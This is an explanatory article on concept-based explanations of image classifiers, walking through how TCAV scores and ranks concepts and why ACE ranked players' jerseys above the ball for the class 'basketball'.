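# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: how TCAV ranks concepts, and why spurious ones can come out on top

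## What does a concept-based explanation tell you that a heat map does not?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The numbers that control these operations, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures rather than from rules written by a programmer. This works well, but nobody can find out what makes a picture count as a zebra by reading the code. Researchers have therefore built methods that try to work out what a trained network's labels depend on.

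Many of these methods produce a heat map, which colours the pixels of one picture according to how strongly they affect the label. Concept-based explanations start from a property that people can name, such as stripes, and estimate how much it pushes the classifier towards a class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the central method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Its standard example is the question of whether stripes matter for "zebra", which a heat map handles badly.

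### From pixels to a label

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on networks including GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed for an image recognition contest and described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. GoogLeNet takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so a photograph of a zebra enters as 150,528 numbers. The network processes these numbers in a series of steps called layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the step before into a new list, which it passes on. The list a layer produces for a particular picture is that layer's activations.

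GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights. The first turns the zebra photograph into a grid of 112 by 112 positions, with 64 numbers at each. At layer 4c, near the middle of the network, the grid is 14 by 14 with 512 numbers per position, or 100,352 in all. Each position still corresponds roughly to a place in the photograph, but none of its 512 numbers has a label such as "stripe" or "hoof". Near the end, the network averages over the grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and converts these into 1,000 final numbers, one for each class.

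These final numbers are the logits. A logit is the raw score of a class, and it can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network applies a formula called the softmax, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, write as follows, with z_k for the logit of class k:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

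Explanation methods usually work with a class's logit rather than its probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives "zebra" a logit of 5 and "horse" a logit of 3. The probability of "zebra" is then about 88%. If the horse logit fell to 1 while the zebra logit stayed at 5, that probability would rise to about 98%.

The last term to define is the gradient. For each number that feeds into a logit, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if that number increased by a tiny amount while the others stayed the same. These numbers can be the pixels of the picture or the activations of any layer along the way, and heat maps and TCAV differ in which they use.

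### What a heat map shows

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a heat map called the class saliency map, which uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels. They start from a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far more complex, but a weighted sum approximates it for images very close to a given picture, and the gradient supplies the weights. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues drop the gradient's plus and minus signs and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would move the logit most, but without the signs, the map does not show whether that change would raise or lower the logit.

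Saliency maps can help locate objects in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained without any boxes, and beat their own fully supervised competition entry from the year before. So a saliency map of a zebra photograph may well highlight the animal's flank.

That still doesn't answer the question about stripes, because the same pixels on the flank also contain short hair, strong contrast and the outline of a horse. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) makes the general point that the maps show which pixels have influence but not what those pixels represent. Looking at more maps is slow, and grouping them by computer doesn't help much, since the groups tend to reflect where the bright spots are rather than what is in them.

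People also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, then checked on pictures without the word whether each network had been using the object or the caption. They showed saliency maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how much the object and the caption had mattered. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. That is a poor result for a tool meant to inform the person looking, though the test was small, used artificial pictures and was run by people proposing a rival method, and trained analysts might do better.

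A heat map can also only colour what is in its picture, and training the viewer can't change that. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep but left it out of the test pictures. The classifier then mistook a sheep in a test picture for a cow, probably because the square was missing. A heat map of that picture can't show the missing square.

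### Turning a concept into a direction

TCAV uses a second set of pictures to define the concept being tested. To test for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, and runs both through the network. The analyst records the activations of one layer for every picture and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two batches apart. The network needs no class called "striped" and no retraining. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

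A linear classifier is one of the simplest kinds of classifier. If a layer has just two activations, each picture can be plotted as a point on a graph. The classifier computes a weighted sum, such as 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second minus 10, and labels the picture "striped" if the result is above zero. The points where the result is exactly zero form a straight line that separates the striped side from the random side.

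If a dot moves 4 to the right and 3 down, it travels parallel to the line, and the sum changes by 12 − 12 = 0. If it moves 3 to the right and 4 up, it travels the same distance but at right angles to the line, and the sum rises by 25, more than for any other step of that length. The weights (3, 4) that sort the dots therefore also give the direction from "not striped" to "striped", as this classifier separates them. With 100,352 activations, the line becomes a flat surface in a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Kim and colleagues call this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV.

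The gradient of the "zebra" logit at the same layer is also a direction, the one in which moving the activations raises the logit fastest. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li explains how to compare the CAV with the gradient using the angle between them. For a given picture, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit if the two are less than 90 degrees apart and lowers it if they are more than 90 degrees apart. TCAV repeats this check over the pictures of zebras and reports the share in which the step raises the logit, so a score of 0.8 for stripes means that it did so in 80% of them.

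TCAV gives one number for a named concept and a whole class, which makes it a global explanation, whereas a saliency map is a local one. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) define a local explanation as one that covers the prediction for a single input, and a global explanation as one that covers an entire model, a class or a set of examples.

The TCAV score does not show where in a picture the stripes are, and it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to ask about and could find pictures for. Ghorbani and colleagues object that people may fail to choose the right concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines concepts with heat maps. It extracts concepts automatically, represents them with CAVs, and draws a heat map for each one to show where it appears and what it contributes.

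### Present, represented, relied on

Testing for named concepts is most useful when a classifier may have learned the wrong ones. For example, photographs of cows usually also show grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" rather well in a collection of such photographs, even though it does not make an animal a cow. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) defines a spurious correlation as a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label means.

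Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give an example of how this can go wrong in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". These are single photographs, picked to illustrate a problem. In a proper test with pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, a classifier's error rate was 19% at familiar sites and 41% at new ones. When the pictures were cropped to the animal, the error rate still rose from 8% to 20%, so the scenery around the animal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

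The claim that a cow classifier "uses grass" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about concept rankings comes from mixing them up. Grass may be *present* in the pictures of cows, which anyone can check by counting. The network may *represent* grass, meaning that its activations carry enough information to tell pictures with grass from pictures without. Or the network may *rely* on grass, meaning that its output would change if someone added or removed the grass and changed nothing else.

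To show that a layer represents a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. The linear classifier behind a CAV is such a probe. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that a successful probe does not show that the network depends on the property, because a layer can hold information that no later step uses.

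A probe can read a good deal about an image from a network that has not been trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of simple shapes in various colours and textures and fed them to networks with random weights. A probe could read the colour perfectly from some layers. They then trained networks to sort the pictures by one property, while the others varied independently and so were useless for the task. Training made the useless properties harder to read, but probes could still recover them more often than chance. A probe that finds grass in a cow classifier may likewise have found information that the classifier does not use.

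A network can represent the right thing without basing its answer on it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures, where the background (water or land) matched the bird 95% of the time. On the combination of bird and background the network handled worst, its accuracy was 73.8%. On a plain grey background, the same network reached 93.7%. When the background matched in every training picture, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could recognise the birds, but a misleading background could still lead them to the wrong answer. They had a head start from earlier training on a large general collection of photographs, although experiments on other pictures without that head start mostly gave similar results.

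Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count black shapes on a grid and found both kinds of mismatch between the information a probe can read and the information the network uses. They copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on another to see whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at a shape's position with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but copying could change the answer from one to two. The result comes from one network on toy pictures, but it is enough to show that both mismatches can occur. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turn the distinction into a general principle and recommend selectively removing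 or changing the information to see whether later computations change as expected.

TCAV falls between a probe and a test of that kind. Its first half is a probe and has the same limits. The second half uses the gradient of the class's logit, so a high score is evidence of more than the network's ability to represent the concept. But the score describes the effect of a tiny change to one layer's activations, which may not match the effect of removing a zebra's stripes from the image.

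Concept rankings can place something else above the object itself. For the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Either the classifier relies on the jerseys, or the ranking misrepresents what the classifier does, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

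## How does TCAV rank concepts for a class?

TCAV scores concepts one at a time. To rank concepts for "basketball", an analyst computes separate scores for jerseys, the ball and the court, using the same network, layer and basketball pictures each time, then sorts the scores from high to low. Any weakness in the individual scores therefore carries over into the ranking.

### Building the vector

The analyst first picks a class, a layer and a concept, then collects a probe set of pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. The pictures need not come from the network's training data. A tutorial for the software library Captum, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, uses 120 pictures of striped textures and 120 random photographs from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that GoogLeNet learned from. Concept pictures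 are usually harder to find than random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that Broden, a widely used collection of concept pictures, averages only about 50 examples per concept, while random pictures are available in almost any number.

The analyst usually trains one of two linear classifiers on the probe set's activations: a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap on either side of the dividing surface, or a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a picture shows the concept. In both cases, the weights form the normal of the dividing surface, the direction at right angles to it.

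The CAV is this normal, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the normal has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Without the scaling, a vector twice as long would seem to have twice the effect on the logit, even though it points in the same direction.

The classifier rarely separates the two halves perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy is typically 80% to 95%. When Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out pictures, accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, but accuracy for objects and people was higher in the later layers. An analyst who looks for jerseys in an early layer may therefore get a poor vector, even if the network represents jerseys well in a later one.

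### From the vector to a score

The next step is to work out, for each picture of the class, how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call this rate the conceptual sensitivity. For a picture x, they define it as:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the picture's activations at the chosen layer, v for the CAV, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit. The expression in the middle is the change in the logit when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε.

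The expression on the right gives the same answer without moving the activations. Here ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient of the logit at that layer, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the CAV and adds the results. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.004.

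The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

X is the set of pictures of the class, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Captum's tutorial applies this to 50 photographs of zebras at three layers of GoogLeNet, using a gradient averaged over several steps. At each layer, the score for stripes is 1 or 0.98, so at most one of the 50 photographs had zero or negative sensitivity.

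A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect, while a score near 0 means that moving towards it almost never raises the logit. A concept at the bottom of a ranking, with a score of 0.02 for example, may therefore push the classifier very strongly away from the class, while one in the middle may have no effect.

### Why a weak concept can come first

The score counts how often the sensitivity is positive and ignores how large it is. An invented example shows what this can do to a ranking. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the jersey CAV is (1, 0) and the ball CAV is (0, 1). The class "basketball" has five pictures, with these gradients:

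| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity to jersey | Sensitivity to ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 3) | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0.1, 2) | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 3) | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | (0.1, 2) | 0.1 | 2 |
| 5 | (0.1, −1) | 0.1 | −1 |
| Mean | | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| TCAV score | | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The jersey comes first because its sensitivity is positive in all five pictures. Yet its mean sensitivity is one-fifteenth of the ball's, and a step towards "ball" raises the logit far more than an equal step towards "jersey" in every picture but the last. A concept with a consistent effect can therefore rank high even if that effect is tiny. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could account for size, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

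Small sensitivities also make the score unstable. Suppose the analyst draws a new batch of random pictures, and both CAVs turn by about 3.4 degrees. The jersey CAV is now (0.998, −0.06), and its sensitivities for the five pictures are roughly −0.08, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.16. Its score drops from 5/5 to 2/5. The ball CAV's score stays at 4/5 because its sensitivities were too far from zero to change sign.

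Wenkmann and Garreau studied this kind of instability in theory and on several real networks. They found that CAVs stabilize as the number of random pictures grows, with ten times as many pictures reducing the variance of the CAV to about a tenth. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is at or very near zero, where even a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the sudden jump at zero, and adds that the instability is greatest for borderline concepts, where an analyst most needs a reliable answer.

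The usual fix is to compute the score several times with different random pictures and report the average. In the invented example, if the CAVs turned by 3.4 degrees the other way in a second run, the jersey would score 5/5 again. Its average over the two runs would be 0.7, which puts it behind the ball. But this fix works only if the jersey CAV varies between runs. With a large and consistent probe set, the CAV might hardly move, and the jersey would keep its perfect score and first place.

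Researchers disagree on how best to use a limited supply of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them into several batches and averaging the scores, which reduced the variance in their experiments. Schnoor and colleagues object that each CAV then comes from fewer pictures and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They would rather train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the count with a smoother measure.

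The count is even cruder in the last layers. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) notes that if the network is linear from the chosen layer onwards, meaning that it only computes weighted sums, the gradient is the same for every picture. A given CAV then raises the logit for all pictures or for none. In GoogLeNet, only a weighted sum remains after the network averages over its grid. Any single CAV from that point therefore scores either 0 or 1, and every concept with a positive effect ties for first place, however small the effect. A CAV trained on two batches of random pictures would also score 0 or 1.

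### The significance test

Any set of pictures will produce a CAV, even if they have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, against a different batch of random pictures each time, and compute a TCAV score for each run. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across the runs.

To check this, they use a t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the spread of the scores. If an average that far from 0.5 would be very unlikely for a concept with no effect, the concept passes. The test is two-sided, so a concept with consistently low scores can also pass.

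Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Without it, an analyst who tests 20 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% threshold can expect one to pass by chance. Kim and colleagues divide the threshold by two, which would turn 5% into 2.5%, whereas Li recommends dividing it by the number of concepts, which would give 0.25% for 20.

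Li also describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. The analyst makes a random CAV by using a random batch of pictures in place of the concept pictures. In Li's example, with 10 random batches of 50 pictures each, stripes and zigzags passed the test for "zebra", and dots did not.

A concept can pass the test even when its effect is small. Suppose that a concept's average score over 500 runs is 0.52, and that the scores typically differ from this average by 0.1. The average is then uncertain by about 0.1/√500, or 0.0045, and its distance from 0.5 is more than four times that. The concept passes easily, although moving towards it raises the logit in barely more than half of the pictures.

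Pfau and colleagues argue that the t-test also passes concepts that have no effect. They tried TCAV on GoogLeNet with pairs that seem unrelated, such as textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron", and every result passed. They propose a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the probe pictures, trains vectors on the shuffled sets, and counts how often these do at least as well as the vector trained on the real labels. With TCAV's own sensitivity measure, this test cut the share of texture results that passed for the shark from 100% to 60%. When they also changed the sensitivity measure, the share fell to 13%.

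According to Pfau and colleagues, the t-test fails because it underestimates how widely the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Their figures are not true error rates, because they chose pairs that seemed unlikely to be connected, and nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet doesn't use colour to recognise an apron.

Even a perfect statistical test could not show that a CAV represents the concept it is named after, because the 500 runs use different random pictures but the same concept pictures. If every jersey picture shows a player in a brightly lit arena, all 500 CAVs may point partly towards players and arenas. Their scores will still be similar, and the concept will pass the test under the name "jersey". Nicolson and colleagues call this kind of mixture entanglement. For example, a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode "red", and its score then includes the effect of red without the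 analyst knowing.

One way to look for this is to sort other pictures by how closely their activations line up with the CAV. Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives often wear suits. They offer this as evidence that CAVs reflect their concepts, but it also shows how easily a CAV can pick up something that merely appears often in the concept pictures.

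### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Stripes and dots are both high-contrast patterns, so classifiers trained to separate each from random photographs may learn much the same thing. For such cases, Kim and colleagues use a relative CAV, which comes from a classifier trained to separate one concept from another. To compare more than two concepts, the analyst trains a classifier to separate each one from a mixture of the others, for example stripes from a mixture of dots and mesh.

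With only two concepts, the relative CAV for dots points in the opposite direction to the one for stripes. Any picture with a positive sensitivity to one has a negative sensitivity to the other, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Even with a relative score of 0.1, dots might raise the logit for the class, but less than stripes do.

A relative CAV can also reverse a ranking. In the basketball example, suppose the relative CAV points straight from jersey to ball, which gives (−0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with the gradient is positive in the first four pictures, where the effect of the ball is much larger, and negative in the fifth. The ball now scores 4/5 and the jersey 1/5, whereas the jersey came first with 5/5 on separate CAVs. The gradients are the same in both cases, but the relative score depends on which effect is larger in each picture.

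The meaning of a ranking therefore depends on what each concept was compared with. A concept such as stripes can score well against random photographs but badly against dots and zigzags, or the reverse.

### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to two networks trained on ImageNet, using all the layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception-V3, a later, related network. Some results matched common sense. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra", and Siberian huskies for "dogsled", although a husky is not part of a sled.

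TCAV ranked arms as more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts Kim and colleagues tried. Earlier work with a different method also found that a network associated dumbbells with the arms that lift them. When researchers generated pictures to activate the network's "dumbbell" unit as strongly as possible, an arm appeared along with the weight.

The concept "female" was also highly relevant to "apron", and concepts for race mattered for "ping-pong ball", in line with an earlier finding that the class was strongly correlated with a particular race. Kim and colleagues stress on their code page that the training labels included neither race nor gender. The networks could have learned these associations from the photographs alone, if women wore most of the aprons and players of one race appeared in most of the table tennis scenes.

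Well before anyone ranked jerseys above a basketball, several of the best-known TCAV results involved contextual concepts, which appear with or around the object but are not part of it. Huskies, arms, women and table tennis players are examples, whereas red paint and stripes are part of the object. These results don't show that the context outranked the object, because researchers mostly compared similar concepts, such as one race with another. A high score for "female" among concepts describing people doesn't establish how it would compare with fabric or apron strings.

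The results also varied between layers: the effect of race on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the end of the network, while textures such as stripes already influenced the score in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues think scores near the end reflect a more direct influence on the prediction. But Pfau and colleagues found that scores generally move further from the neutral value in later layers, which they attribute to the rest of the network being closer to linear. Some of the increase for race could therefore come from the method rather than the network.

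The significance test caught one misleading result. At a middle layer of GoogLeNet, some CAVs for "dotted" gave high scores for "zebra". Those CAVs failed the test, and among the ones that passed, stripes were consistently the most important. The test is designed to catch scores like these, which are high in some runs but not in others. But it may not always work so well. When Pfau and colleagues reconstructed two of the 2018 experiments on GoogLeNet, with somewhat different probe sets, every TCAV result passed the t-test.

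Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors look for scored high and an unrelated sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored rather high. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, which fits this ranking. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

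## How did jerseys come to rank above the ball?

In the experiments described so far, people chose which concepts to test. The jersey concept came instead from Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method that Ghorbani and colleagues developed to find concepts without human labels. ACE cuts up photographs of a class, groups the pieces that produce similar activations in the network, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. The ranking for "basketball" therefore depends on the cutting and grouping as well as on the score.

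### How ACE finds its concepts

ACE starts with 50 training photographs of a class. An algorithm called SLIC divides each one into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, set to produce 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that large patches can capture whole objects and small ones can capture textures and colours. This yields about 7,250 patches per class.

ACE compares the pieces by running them through the network being explained, here an Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet. The network accepts only pictures of one size, so ACE crops each piece, fills the gaps around it with grey and stretches the result to fit, which can distort it. It then records the activations at a late layer called mixed_8, and counts two pieces as similar if their activations are close. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as the best compromise between matching textures and matching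 objects.

An algorithm called K-means then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each piece to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats until little changes. ACE keeps only the 40 pieces closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the original 7,250 remain. This removes odd pieces that would make a cluster hard to recognise, but it also means that at least 86% of the pieces are not used to compute the CAVs.

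ACE also drops rare clusters. It keeps a cluster if its pieces come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These counts presumably precede the cut to 40.) The rule is meant to exclude things like an unusual patch of grass in a single photograph, which can produce many similar pieces without being typical of the class.

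Each remaining cluster then serves as the set of concept pictures for a CAV, and ACE sorts the clusters by TCAV score. The clusters have no names at this point, so somebody has to look at the image pieces and decide that they show jerseys.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the clusters. They showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% of participants on average gave the same word or a synonym. In one case, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so people can recognise a cluster and still disagree about what the concept is.

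A concept is supposed to be recognisable, consistent and important for predicting the class. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues found these requirements "somewhat vague", and the last doesn't specify how to measure importance. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), who built an interactive tool on top of ACE, take importance to mean that the concept must be necessary for the prediction. The TCAV score doesn't test for necessity, so a concept could rank first even if the network would give the same label without it.

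### Jerseys, lettering and asphalt

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, above the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training photographs from the class and found a jersey in 48. They believed the network had learned a real-world correlation and was using it to make predictions.

The count shows that the network had many examples from which to learn the association, but how well jerseys predict the label also depends on how often they appear in photographs of other classes. A network that relied only on jerseys would have trouble telling basketball from other sports with similar clothing.

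For "police van", the results were closer to what a person would expect. The word "Police" on the vehicle was important, and the asphalt under it was not. Ghorbani and colleagues note that asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and should therefore form a consistent cluster. Its poor result suggests that being common is not enough to put a concept at the top. The lettering shows that a fairly small part of an object can rank high.

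Some rankings were surprising even though they involved only parts of the object. For "carousel", the lights ranked above the seats. A person might define a carousel by its seats, but other objects also have seats, and rows of lights may be easier for a network to recognise.

Ghorbani and colleagues discuss the order of the jerseys and the ball, but not the size of the gap between them. Scores for other classes suggest that such gaps can be small. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a quicker way to compute CAVs, includes a new run of ACE on three of the original classes with Inception-V3. The concepts resembled those in the 2019 study. With ordinary CAVs, the top four had these TCAV scores:

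| Rank | Lionfish | Zebra | Police van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The scores of the top three concepts for "police van" are only 0.02 apart. Switching to the quicker CAVs raised the top score for that class from 0.78 to 0.88, a change five times as large. Wenkmann and Garreau found that scores also shift between runs. If the "basketball" scores were as close as the "police van" scores, another run could have put a different concept first.

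### Adding, removing and scattering concepts

To check that high-ranking concepts matter, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training pictures, and cut them up in the same way as before. They matched each piece to the concept whose examples it most resembled. In one test, they added the concepts to a picture one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. In the other, they removed the concepts from the complete photograph in the same order.

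When Ghorbani and colleagues showed the network only the top five concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing these five made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random order and from the bottom of the ranking up.

These tests come closer than the TCAV score to measuring what the network needs. But they treat the top five concepts as a group, and the figures are averages over 100 classes. They can't show whether the first concept matters more than the second, or how removing only the jerseys would affect the classification of a basketball photograph. If the jerseys ranked first and the ball fourth, swapping them would not change the result for the top five.

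The size of the concepts could also have affected the results. Removing five concepts that cover most of a photograph will hurt the network's predictions more than removing five that cover a small part of it, whatever the network has learned about them. The comparison with a random order accounts for this only if high-ranking concepts aren't usually larger than the rest.

In a third test, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 pictures for each class by scattering pieces of its top four concepts at random over a blank background, then had the network label them. The network labeled more than 80% correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. These results are far above the rate for random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, although the paper gives it as 0.001%.

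In one of the successes, the network labelled a picture of scattered jerseys alone "basketball". So jerseys can be enough for the label, at least on a blank background, and this finding doesn't depend on a tiny change in the activations. But the test doesn't settle whether jerseys should rank above the ball, since a picture of scattered balls might have produced the same label. It also doesn't show whether the network would still produce the label without jerseys when a ball is visible. For the other 80 classes, the network failed on at least a fifth of the scattered pictures, so the layout or the rest of the photograph often mattered too.

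### How the method could favour jerseys

ACE can only rank concepts that it isolates, and a jersey is probably easier to isolate than a ball. Inception-V3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. At the finest setting, ACE divides each picture into 80 pieces that average about 1,120 pixels, the area of a square 33 pixels wide. A ball 20 pixels across covers about 310 pixels, so it could easily end up in the same piece as a hand or part of the crowd. SLIC follows differences in colour, so an orange ball against a dark background may still get its own piece. But a jersey is usually larger, and most photographs of a match show several.

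This would give jerseys an advantage at every later step. Nearly every photograph supplies many similar jersey pieces, which form a tight cluster and produce a consistent CAV. Pieces that mix the ball with fingers, floor and faces may spread over several clusters, and ACE could discard them or produce a CAV that only partly reflects the ball. The ball would then rank low or be missing from the list, even if the network relied on it heavily.

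Huang and colleagues describe a case that may have a similar cause. In their tool, tiger stripes had a strongly negative effect on the class "tiger cat", although many photographs with that label showed tigers. The animals in those photographs tended to be small, and Huang and colleagues think the network had trouble detecting the stripes at that size.

Common concepts can also appear more than once. In one class, Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. They don't know whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or whether ACE should have merged them. Either way, a varied background can take several places near the top of a list, which makes the object look less important than if the background counted only once.

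The grey filling could also skew the CAV. *ACE*, the code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released with their study, compares the pieces of each concept with randomly selected ImageNet photographs, which have no grey filling and haven't been stretched in the same way. A linear classifier could separate the two groups partly by these differences, so the CAV might point partly towards "cut-out on grey" rather than "jersey".

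Every cluster gets the same treatment, so the treatment alone can't explain why jerseys rank above the ball. It might still affect the order if some shapes leave more grey than others. A round ball fills about 79% of the smallest square around it, while a rectangular piece of cloth can fill its box completely. Ghorbani and colleagues say that resizing works fine in practice, but that their way of comparing pieces works best with networks that can handle changes in size and proportions.

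The study used layer mixed_8 of Inception-V3, but the example command in the released code uses layer 4c of GoogLeNet, and the release includes weights only for GoogLeNet. If this command produced a different ranking, that would therefore not refute the original one.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues worried about people trusting the extracted concepts too much. The reviewer warned that segmentation programs can "extract garbage", and that nobody can debug a network with bad concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns meaningless or inconsistent clusters, but report that none reached the top five. That is reassuring about the jerseys, which people can recognise easily. It doesn't help with the ball, because readers can't tell from a list of coherent concepts that one is missing.

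### Do later methods find the same thing?

The follow-up studies discussed here show which parts of ACE's results still hold when the network or the method changes, but none of them reports a new result for "basketball".

Huang and colleagues also used ACE and TCAV, but on GoogLeNet and with 10 clusters per class instead of 25. They obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes. For "zebra", the top three concepts were all stripe patterns, which ranked above the desert and grassland in the background.

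Results for the police van were less consistent. Huang and colleagues asked ten people without expertise in deep learning to explore their results, and one asked why the "police" letters had a negative influence on that class. In the 2019 study, the lettering had counted in favour of the label. However, this was a single remark, probably about a single photograph, and the two studies used different networks. Another participant complained that background patches were at the top of a list, above concepts from the middle that should have ranked higher.

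*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different way of finding concepts, called HU-MCD, that avoids several of ACE's weak points. It cuts up photographs with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people, so the pieces follow the edges of objects more closely. It also makes the classifier ignore parts of a picture at each layer, instead of covering those parts with grey, and keeps each piece at its original size and proportions.

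HU-MCD also splits the logit exactly into a contribution from each concept and a remainder for whatever the concepts don't cover. Its ranking therefore reflects the size of each concept's effect, which the TCAV score ignores. A large remainder is a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and ACE gives no such sign.

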